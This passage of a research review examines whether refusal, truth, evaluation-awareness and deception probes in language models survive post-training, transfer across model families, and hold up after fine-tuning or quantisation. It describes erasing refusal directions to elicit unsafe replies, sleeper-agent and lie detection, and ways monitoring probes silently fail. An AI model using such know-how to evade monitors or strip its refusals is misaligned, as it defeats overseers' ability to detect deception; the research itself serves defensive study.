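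| Direction | Cosine with the base model's direction | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace, 7B | 0.757 | Cosine with base stays at 0.757 to 0.759 |
| Evaluation awareness, 7B | 0.72 | Cosine of at least 0.998 between stages |
| Evaluation awareness, 32B | 0.83 | Cosine of at least 0.998 between stages |
| Refusal, 7B | 0.155 | Only the final Instruct model compared |

The moral subspace may have kept changing even though its cosine with the base model stayed constant, because a direction can rotate while keeping the same angle to a fixed one. Heidari and colleagues compared the later stages with each other, which rules out such rotation for evaluation awareness. Using the same 16 pairs at every stage may have slightly raised the cosines between those stages, but it would also have raised the cosine with the base model, which was much lower.

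In the 7B model, the moral and evaluation-awareness directions turned by similar amounts, 41 and 44 degrees. Taken with the simultaneous shift in all seven harm directions, this suggests that SFT moves much of activation space together. Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral change as a rigid rotation, based on the cosine and an unchanged number of dimensions. Both are consistent with a rotation but don't establish one. Researchers could test this more strongly by fitting the rotation on unrelated prompts and checking whether it maps the base model's moral directions onto the later ones.

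A shared rotation of this size would leave a cosine of about 0.7 between the base model's refusal-like direction and the Instruct model's refusal direction, but Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.155, so the rotation doesn't account for the difference. Noise doesn't either, since both directions had a reliability of 0.99. The measured cosine is about twice the cutoff for random directions with a realistic spread (0.070), so the two directions are slightly similar. They did not converge as pretraining ended. Over 13 checkpoints of the last pretraining stage, the refusal-like direction's cosine with its own final position rose from 0.93 to 1, while its cosine with the Instruct model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

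A direction can gain influence over behaviour even after it has almost stopped changing. When Heidari and colleagues pushed OLMo-3's activations towards the evaluation side of the direction, the models more often wrote that they were being tested. This effect grew with each training stage and became concentrated in fewer layers, although the direction hardly moved after SFT. A direction used for monitoring could therefore look unchanged after an update even though it now affects the model's behaviour far more.

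### Truth carries over from base models and refusal mostly doesn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied both truth and refusal in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and added Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B for refusal. The SFT versions were trained separately from the Instruct models and are not earlier stages of them. For example, the Llama SFT version is the base model trained on the open Tülu 3 collection, while the Instruct version comes from Meta's own post-training.

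Each prompt contained four labelled statements and a fifth for the model to classify as TRUE or FALSE. The truth direction was the difference between the mean last-token activations for true and false statements. The truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarity. A frozen probe from the base model also classified the other models' activations about as well as their own probes did.

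They then added or subtracted the direction to flip the models' answers. They measured the effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) divided by the largest possible change. For example, if this difference averages −0.6 on false statements and adding the direction raises it to 0.76, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. In Llama Instruct, effects on six test sets ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction. The two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on any test set.

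For refusal, Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' procedure and kept the most effective candidate direction from each model. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from the other two models. The next table gives the share of Llama's replies that opened with a refusal phrase, out of 100 prompts of each kind.

| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful requests, direction erased | Harmless requests, direction added |
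|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | Base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | No intervention | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | Base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The Instruct model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely, and the base model's direction has hardly any effect on them. The base model's direction transferred substantially to the SFT model, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Erasing that direction had no effect, but erasing the SFT model's own direction lowered refusals only to 79%, so erasure is a weak test in that model.

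Two details of the method may exaggerate the contrast between the refusal and truth directions. Du and colleagues chose the best layer and token separately for each model, which can lower the cosine similarity between the models' refusal vectors. They also added each refusal vector at its original length, so the base model's vector may have had little effect in Instruct partly because it was short. Neither detail explains why erasing that vector in Instruct failed, since erasure doesn't depend on the vector's length and they applied it at every layer. They report the same conclusion for Qwen and Gemma.

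The results from the siblings are more encouraging for reusing a refusal direction. Erasing the SFT model's direction from Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%, although the two models learned to refuse from different data. The directions in Chang and colleagues' two copies of one base model, which were trained on identical data, were closer still, with a cosine of 0.947. For refusal, the evidence from Llama and OLMo-3 suggests that such copies agree because similar training changes them in the same way, rather than because both stay close to the base model.

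### Do base models already have a refusal direction?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues argued in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that base models already have. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, they could both trigger and prevent refusals in the base model using a direction taken from the chat model. Preventing refusals is the stronger evidence, because almost any model might produce "I cannot" if a direction is added strongly enough. A base model that stops refusing when the chat model's direction is removed must have been using something close to that direction.

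Labunets found no refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-2-1B. For each released checkpoint, he computed a difference-of-means direction with 60 harmful prompts and measured how far erasing it reduced refusals. The base model hardly refused, and erasing its direction had a negligible effect. The SFT model refused nearly everything harmful, and erasing its direction reduced refusals, though less than in the DPO, reinforcement-learning and Instruct models. From SFT onwards, the directions were closely aligned with the final one at every layer. Labunets and Reblitz-Richardson both conclude that post-training largely creates the refusal direction.

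This disagreement is partly about which models refuse and when. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so its refusal rate depends on whether the prompt looks like a conversation with a careful assistant. In a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, a co-author reported that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare "User/Assistant" prompt. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were incompetent. Pretraining data also affect refusal. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, was an exception to the pattern that Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen and Gemma. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data.

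Labunets's test is also limited when a model rarely refuses, because erasing a direction then can't reduce refusals much, whether or not the direction exists. In base Llama-3.1-8B, for example, erasing the direction lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, but adding it raised them from 1% to 59%. Judging by erasure alone, one would have concluded that the direction barely mattered.

The difference-of-means estimator could explain much of the remaining difference between the base and chat models' directions. Suppose both models have the same two axes. The first coordinate rises by 1 when a request is harmful, and the second rises by 3 when the model decides to refuse. A chat model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a difference of means of (1, 3). A base model that refuses 10% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has (1, 0.3). The cosine between them is only 0.58,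 and it would be 0.32 if the base model never refused. The cosine is low because the difference of means mostly reflects the decision to refuse in the chat model and harmful content in the base model.

The same example reproduces the one-way transfer. In the base model, a refused request has the activation (1, 3), and erasing the chat model's direction from it removes the entire refusal signal. Erasing the base model's direction from the same activation in the chat model only reduces the second coordinate from 3 to about 2.5. Chat directions would therefore work in base models, as Kissane and colleagues found, but base directions would fail in chat models, as Du and colleagues found.

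Some evidence from OLMo-3 fits this account. The base model's refusal-like direction had 0.33 of its length in the moral subspace, above the chance cutoff of 0.291, while the Instruct model's refusal direction had 0.14, below its cutoff of 0.26. This would be expected if the base direction mostly reflects the content of the requests, though the base model's margin over chance is small. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted refused requests with accepted ones, which should isolate the decision better than harmfulness labels do. But he appears to have used the same 800 prompts for both models, and a base model that seldom refuses can't have refused all 400 in the refused group.

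The estimator probably doesn't explain everything, because Kissane and colleagues used one method and still found a difference between LLaMA 1 and later models. It could have caused the published tests to miss a refusal mechanism in OLMo's base models, but that doesn't show that one exists. A better test would take a base model that refuses a good share of harmful requests and compare the harmful requests it refused with those it answered, so that harmful content largely cancels out. It would then align the base and chat models' activation spaces and compare the resulting direction with one computed the same way and at the same place in the chat model. For now, the most likely answer is that some base models already have a usable refusal direction, especially those whose pretraining data included assistant transcripts, and that computing a harmful-minus-harmless difference in the base model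 is a poor way to find it.

### How refusal training could produce the direction

Labunets also ran experiments on the cause, which the checkpoint comparison couldn't isolate. He started from the fact that refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. Suppose the target reply to a harmful prompt begins with token r. Let w_r be that token's output vector and w̄ the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is then w̄ − w_r, so a step of gradient descent moves the activation towards w_r. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for nearly all harmful prompts towards the same vector. It pushes the activations for harmless prompts in different directions, and the difference between the two groups becomes a single refusal direction.

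To test this, Labunets computed how a small training step on each harmful prompt would change OLMo-2-1B-Instruct's activations. At layer 7, steps towards refusing moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards complying or random text moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had a mean absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven datasets, which is far above chance but leaves much of the direction unexplained. He computed these steps from a model that had already finished its refusal training, so they may differ from the steps that first created the direction.

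Labunets's fine-tuning experiment is more direct. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused 60% of the time. The experiment uses the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates. For the matrix that records which token each refusal starts with, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common first token, so it is 1 if all refusals begin with "I" and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. With more first tokens, the activations on refused prompts spread over more dimensions, and erasing the single refusal direction prevented fewer refusals.

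The experiment used one small model and 40 prompts, but it isolates a cause because only the wording of the refusals varied. It suggests that a developer could change a model's refusal direction by rewording the refusals in its training data, without changing which requests the model declines. The developer would be unlikely to mention such a change in release notes, but a team using a refusal probe would have reason to refit the probe afterward.

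### Changing the training method or the data

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B). All six methods used versions of one preference dataset and updated only a small set of added weights. The team then fitted a new linear probe in each resulting model to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

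| Method | What it learns from | How well a linear probe separates preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | Better, and best of the six |
| GRPO | Rewards compared within a group of replies | Better |
| PPO | Rewards for the model's own replies | About the same |
| SimPO | Preference pairs, without a reference model | About the same |
| DPO | Preference pairs, with a reference model | Worse in Llama and Qwen |
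| ORPO | Example replies plus a penalty on rejected ones | Worse in Llama and Qwen |

The ORPO result may reflect general damage to the model, since Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. DPO left the benchmark scores roughly unchanged, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its effect. Sinha and colleagues attribute the DPO effect to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share.

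That seems to conflict with OLMo-3, where DPO barely moved the moral and evaluation-awareness directions. But DPO trains on preferences, so one would expect it to affect a preference direction most. The starting models had also already been post-trained, and the probes were new, so the experiment shows how readable preferences are after each method, not how far a refusal or deception direction turns. It is still a reason not to assume that every developer's preference training changes directions as little as OLMo-3's DPO stage did.

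The data can matter as much as the method, even when the model's representation of the input doesn't change. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what probes can extract from base and post-trained models with what the models answer. For statements with negations, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. Post-training made answers worse on average when models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, this change happened during SFT.

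To test the role of the data, Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news articles to an otherwise identical fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where it tended to call human messages AI-written and AI messages human. Probes applied to the texts themselves changed little, so a monitor built on such a probe would have scored the texts much as before even though the model's answers changed.

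## Comparing model families and sizes

Successive checkpoints of one training run have roughly the same activation axes, but Llama and Qwen never had axes in common. Researchers who say that a safety probe generalises across model families may mean either that the same recipe (the same labelled texts and fitting method) produces a working probe in every family, or that a probe fitted in one family works in another. Much of the published evidence concerns the recipe, but a team could reuse a probe without collecting new labels only if the second claim held.

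A raw cosine can't be used to tell whether two families share a direction, because it is undefined when their activations have different widths. Their tokenisers can also split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so there is no obvious match between positions. Researchers usually avoid the token mismatch by taking one activation per prompt, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

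Probes can fail to transfer between models even when the models have the same width. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers, so a probe from one can run unchanged on the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this on multiple-choice trivia in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. The mean AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes tested on their own model. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, as one might expect if each probe pointed in an arbitrary direction in the other model.

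### The same recipe in different families

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early example of a method for fitting probes that works in several models. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, and then to pursue a dangerous hidden goal. Anthropic fitted its probes on generic pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and then "no". The pairs had no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, but the probes predicted when a model would switch with an AUROC above 0.99. The same pairs gave good probes for several base models, but that doesn't show that a probe from one base model would work in another.

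*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested a simpler form of dishonesty in five models. Zolfaghari made two copies of each model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. One copy learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether a logistic-regression probe could tell the honest activations from the dishonest ones.

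| Model | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning | Same probe on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.805 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three seeds) | 0.720 to 0.746 | 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.999 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.913 |

The four larger models reached these scores within the first three layers, while Pythia-1.4B took 23 layers. An earlier version of the study, *When LLMs Learn to Be Consistently Wrong* (2026), reported a peak AUROC of only 0.705 for Pythia-1.4B, which suggested that small models might lack the signal. The revised figure is 0.9997, so the only remaining sign of a size effect is the weaker transfer to MMLU. That may reflect differences in training, because Pythia had a lower learning rate than the other models and LoRA changed fewer of its weights.

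A control experiment makes all these scores hard to interpret. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty, and probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Linear probes can apparently identify almost any fine-tuned copy. Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate, because its direction had a mean cosine below 0.05 with the direction that distinguished the control copies. However, each pair of copies probably differs in its own arbitrary way, so the cosine would be low even if the honesty probe only detected which copy the activations came from. A better test would apply a probe trained on one honest–dishonest pair to another pair trained with a different seed.

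The probes also failed on reworded TruthfulQA questions, where AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface wording. Oddly, though, rewording the questions hurt the probes more than switching to MMLU, where the questions are entirely different. She had lost the original computing environment and may have used differently trained copies of the models for the rewording test. That could explain the result, because a probe that recognises one particular copy would fail on another.

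Even if the signal is genuine, this dishonesty is probably easier to detect than spontaneous deception. The dishonest copy learned to answer every question wrongly, so training could have shifted all its activations in the same way, and the probe would only have needed to detect that shift. A model that deceives strategically produces honest and deceptive answers with the same weights, and may lie only when it has something to gain. Its operator is also unlikely to have labelled examples of those lies. Luikham found a smaller gap between instructed and spontaneous deception within one model. Probes classified instructed deception perfectly at all five layers tested, and spontaneous deception with 0.91 to 0.93 accuracy.

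*Did you lie?* reports less encouraging results on trained lying. It tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie. Zolfaghari's probes had an easier task, because they were trained on the dishonest copy's own activations and only had to distinguish them from an honest copy's. A practical detector has to find the lies among a single model's answers.

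A probing method that works in every model family may still work only on data similar to its training data. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* applied the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but only 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. Probes don't reliably transfer better in larger models, since in Gemma 3 transfer to unfamiliar response styles was worst in the largest model.

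The recipe can also fail differently in each architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted harm probes in transformers, in the recurrent models Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, and in Zamba2, which combines attention with recurrent layers. In Llama, Mistral and Zamba2, probes trained on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed this in all three models except in Zamba2's recurrent layers. RWKV-6's probe never had this fault, but one well-known jailbreak template lowered its detection rate from 100% to zero. A team that uses one recipe in several families therefore has to test every model for each known fault.

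### Describing an activation by its angles to anchors

Relative representations offer a way to transfer the probe itself between models. The method replaces an activation's coordinates with its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Moschella and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Bakker and Louizos use it to compare language models.

1. Choose the anchors and put them in a fixed order. They don't need labels.
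2. Run the first model on the anchors and store one activation for each.
3. For each labelled training example, compute the angle between its activation and every anchor's activation. With 300 anchors, this gives 300 numbers, whatever the model's width.
4. Fit a linear probe on those numbers.
5. Run the second model on the same anchors, compute the angles in its own activation space, and apply the probe unchanged.

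Suppose model A has two coordinates and model B has three, and a team uses three anchors.

| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Angles to anchors in A | Angles to anchors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | | |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | | |
| Anchor 3 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | | |
| Harmful prompt | (1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | 45°, 45°, 180° | 55°, 55°, 145° |
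| Harmless prompt | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 135°, 45°, 90° | 135°, 45°, 90° |

In model A, the prompts differ in their angles to anchors 1 and 3 but not to anchor 2. Logistic regression therefore gives anchor 2 no weight, and the probe's score is proportional to the third angle minus the first. This difference is 135 for the harmful prompt and −45 for the harmless one, so the threshold is halfway between, at 45. In model B, the same probe gives 90 and −45, so it still classifies both prompts correctly. The harmful prompt scores lower than in A because B's first coordinate encodes something that A doesn't represent.

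Rotating a model's axes or scaling all its activations by the same factor preserves angles, but stretching some axes more than others or shifting every activation by the same vector changes them. The method still assumes, therefore, that the two models arrange inputs in a similar way.

An anchored probe still corresponds roughly to a direction in each model. If it used cosines instead of angles, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its score for an activation x would be

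w₁ cos(x, a₁) + w₂ cos(x, a₂) + … = x̂ · (w₁â₁ + w₂â₂ + …),

where the hats mark vectors scaled to length one. The bracket is a direction built from the model's own anchor activations. The team transfers the weights, and each model supplies the vectors to combine. With 300 anchors, the probe can only read directions within the space those 300 activations span.

### How well anchored probes transfer

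Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before computing angles, which avoids matching layers between models. They tested six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used a separate set of four models for mathematics. For each target model, they chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models. This step, which they call calibration, uses no labels from the target.

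| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe, raw activations | Target's own probe, anchored | Transferred probe, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose (six trivia sets) | 0.995 to 1.000 | 0.996 to 1.000 | 0.983 to 0.999 |
| Which of two options is correct, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Which of two options is correct, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
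| Whether the model's reply is unsafe, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct, from its first 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Transfer worked best for predicting the model's choice, where it lowered AUROC by at most 0.015. This is also the least informative test for safety, because a model about to write "B" has to represent that letter somewhere. Transfer lowered AUROC more for unsafe replies, and the drop understates how much detection worsened. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies to BeaverTails prompts, the transferred probe caught 64% of unsafe replies, compared with 82% for the target's own anchored probe.

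The low TruthfulQA average comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Every probe transferred to it scored near chance, with a mean of 0.464, although the model's own probe worked well. The model answered only 56% of these two-option questions correctly. Across all the trivia tests, transfer was worse for models that answered less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A team could treat low accuracy as a warning that a probe may transfer poorly, but measuring a target model's accuracy requires labelled questions.

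The target model's poor ability at a task doesn't explain every failed transfer. On mathematics, transfer to GPT-OSS-20B was near chance (0.52 to 0.53), while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Trivia probes transferred to the same model with a mean AUROC of 0.944, so its activation space is arranged like the other models' in some respects. Bakker and Louizos suggest that its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network, may be the cause, but they tested no other model of this kind on mathematics. For unsafe replies to Toxic-chat prompts, AUROC was 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B, so a good result on one new family is weak evidence that a probe will work on another.

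Bakker and Louizos also compared three sizes of Llama on predicting the correct answer to MMLU questions.

| Source of probe | AUROC on the 1B model | AUROC on the 8B model | AUROC on the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B model | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B model | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe worked far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. Training on the small model evidently produced useful weights for the anchors, even though that model's activations separate right from wrong answers poorly. A team could therefore develop a probe on a small model with less compute, but this may not hold for deception, which a 1B model might not represent in the same way as a 70B model.

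The evidence on deception comes from *Rift*, which also used relative representations for its cross-family probe. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 and SmolLM2 was weaker than transfer within a family, where AUROC averaged 0.873 even when the method of eliciting lies changed.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Anchors remove the need to fit a map between models, but other methods fit one. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) trained a separate map for each pair of language models and used it to transfer interventions such as steering vectors. A simple version is a ridge map, the matrix W that minimises the total squared distance between Wxᵢ and yᵢ, where xᵢ and yᵢ are paired activations from the two models, plus a penalty on large entries in W. Unlike a Procrustes rotation, W can stretch some axes and shrink others.

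That flexibility can produce false agreement. If the target's activations on the paired prompts varied along only one axis, the difference between harmful and harmless, a ridge map would send every source direction to that axis or to zero. Even a meaningless direction could then match the harm direction perfectly. Bosco and Srinivasan found a weaker version of this effect in real models, where random source directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping.

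They therefore used rotations to test whether different architectures share a refusal direction. Besides moving harm probes, they rotated Llama's refusal direction into other models, removed it from those models' activations and measured how often the models then gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts. For comparison, they removed a rotated random direction, adjusted to exclude the target model's own refusal direction.

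| Model and place | Unsafe replies, nothing removed | Rotated refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, recurrent layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing Llama's. The RWKV-6 result looks weaker because the random direction also had a large effect, but human raters found far fewer unsafe replies in that control (5.9% of only 17 replies). The effect in Zamba2's attention layers was too small to be conclusive.

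These results depend on rescaling each coordinate to the same standard deviation before fitting the rotation. Without that step, the rotated directions from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and removing them barely changed its behaviour. After rescaling, both cosines were 0.998. A team that skipped this step could easily have concluded that the architectures don't share the direction.

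Rotations also work for concepts unrelated to safety. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took vectors that each promote a single word and mapped them between 17 language models, using 56 source–target pairs from different families. About halfway through the network, rotated vectors promoted the intended word above 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for ridge maps and 98.2% for the target model's own vectors. The test words were not used to fit the maps, so the maps generalized to new words.

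### How much paired data the methods need

Chang and colleagues compared models that split text into the same tokens, so they could pair activations token by token and get about 25 pairs per instruction. Comparisons across families usually get one pair per prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their main maps on 150 to 250 prompts. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for unsafe replies. More anchors didn't help much. On trivia, 100 worked about as well as 400, and on a larger set of MMLU questions, 300 did slightly better than 1,000.

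So few pairs leave most of a full rotation undetermined. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses rotations to align activations across languages, chooses the best-fitting rotation closest to the identity. That choice has no special meaning between model families, whose axes are unrelated to begin with. The undetermined part matters little for a harm direction if the paired prompts are themselves harmful and harmless, because most of the direction then lies in the dimensions that the data determine. But a direction for something absent from those prompts, such as sandbagging, could map to almost any direction in the other model.

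Another solution is to keep only the main axes of variation. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reduces each model to 100 dimensions before rotating, which also works for models of different widths. A rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 free parameters, compared with about 8.4 million for a rotation in 4,096 dimensions and 16.8 million for an unrestricted linear map in 4,096 dimensions. However, the reduction discards any signal outside the main axes, which may include the signal from a rare behaviour like deception.

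### Whether the map or the source direction does the work

Chang and colleagues, like Bosco and Srinivasan, argue that a rotation can't create a direction, so any rotated direction that works must do so because of the source model. But a rotation fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts may simply have lined up the two classes. The random-direction control doesn't rule this out, because the same rotation would map an unrelated direction somewhere else.

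A result from Bakker and Louizos suggests that coarse agreement between models may be enough for probes to transfer. They hid which anchors corresponded across two models, then tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They matched only 20.7% correctly, but safety probes using this matching kept over 90% of their AUROC. Many of the wrong matches may have paired anchors on similar topics, which would give nearly the same angles. If so, the transferred information could be little more than which broad group of prompts an activation resembles.

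Bosco and Srinivasan's test with few target examples is better evidence that the source model contributes something. They ran labelled prompts through Falcon-Mamba and used the same results both to compute a difference-of-means direction and to fit a ridge map that carried over Llama's refusal direction. They then tested both directions on a category of harm missing from those prompts. With 4 prompts, the mapped direction had an AUROC of 0.78 and the direct one 0.75. With 64, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.87, and at a 5% false-positive rate the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the direct one 62.8%.

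The formula for the ridge map shows where this gain comes from. If the columns of X and Y are the source and target activations on the k prompts, a source direction d maps to

Wd = Yc, where c = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹d

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a weighted sum of the target's k activations, as in an anchored probe, and the weights c depend only on the source. A difference of means is also a weighted sum of those k activations, with equal weights within each class. Both methods therefore had the same target activations to work with, and the improvement came from better weights, which the source had learned from many more labelled prompts.

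Transferring a harm probe to a new model has limited practical benefit. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a team with many labelled prompts can usually run them through the new model and refit the probe. When tested only on familiar categories of harm, the mapped direction had no advantage over refitting, even with 4 prompts. Transfer would be more useful for deception, where labels depend on what each model says, so a team has to collect new ones for every model. But neither Bosco and Srinivasan nor Bakker and Louizos tested deception.

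Fitting the map on data without the concept would better separate the two explanations. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) does this for emotion vectors, fitting the rotation on 3,000 photographs of neutral faces and then, as a control, on 3,000 ordinary images. The equivalent for a deception probe would be to fit the map only on honest conversations and then test whether the transferred direction detects lies.

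## Applying an unchanged probe to an updated model

An updated model starts with its parent's axes, so an operator can keep using the old probe without anchors or a fitted map. Results from two studies seem to conflict on whether this works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that light fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in nearly half of the tests. Tsatsos tested models that their developers had retrained far more heavily, and the old probes lost almost no performance.

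### Which updates damage a probe

Duan fitted logistic-regression probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to twelve altered versions. Five versions used different kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. Three had LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on removing personal information from text. Three more had the same adapters merged into the model's weights. For the last, Duan used QLoRA, training a safety adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

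Each test cell combined a model, an update, one of four monitored properties, one of six layers and one of five random subsets of the training data. Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
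| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The 720 LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuned models, and the merged cells mostly repeat those results because merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes. The evidence is therefore narrower than the number of cells makes it look. Still, the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large, appears in both models, and holds for any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07.

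It is less clear that QLoRA is worse than LoRA. The QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages three adapters, so the training data may explain part of the difference.

Quantisation probably does little harm to an unchanged probe because it rounds the existing weights and is designed to keep the model's outputs the same. Duan did not test methods such as QuaRot, which also rotate the residual stream and so would break an unadjusted probe.

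The damage also depended on what the probe detects.

| Monitor | Positive examples | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Texts containing personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful requests from the WildGuardMix dataset | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | Synthetic prompts about high-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
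| Refusal | Unsafe prompts from the XSTest dataset | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

A third of the cells in each row cover quantised models, on which the probes hardly ever failed. On fine-tuned models alone, the privacy probes lost at least 0.05 in more than 80% of cells. Duan suggests that fine-tuning easily displaces the presence of personal information because it is a narrow feature, represented along directions in which activations vary little. Some of the adapters also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information.

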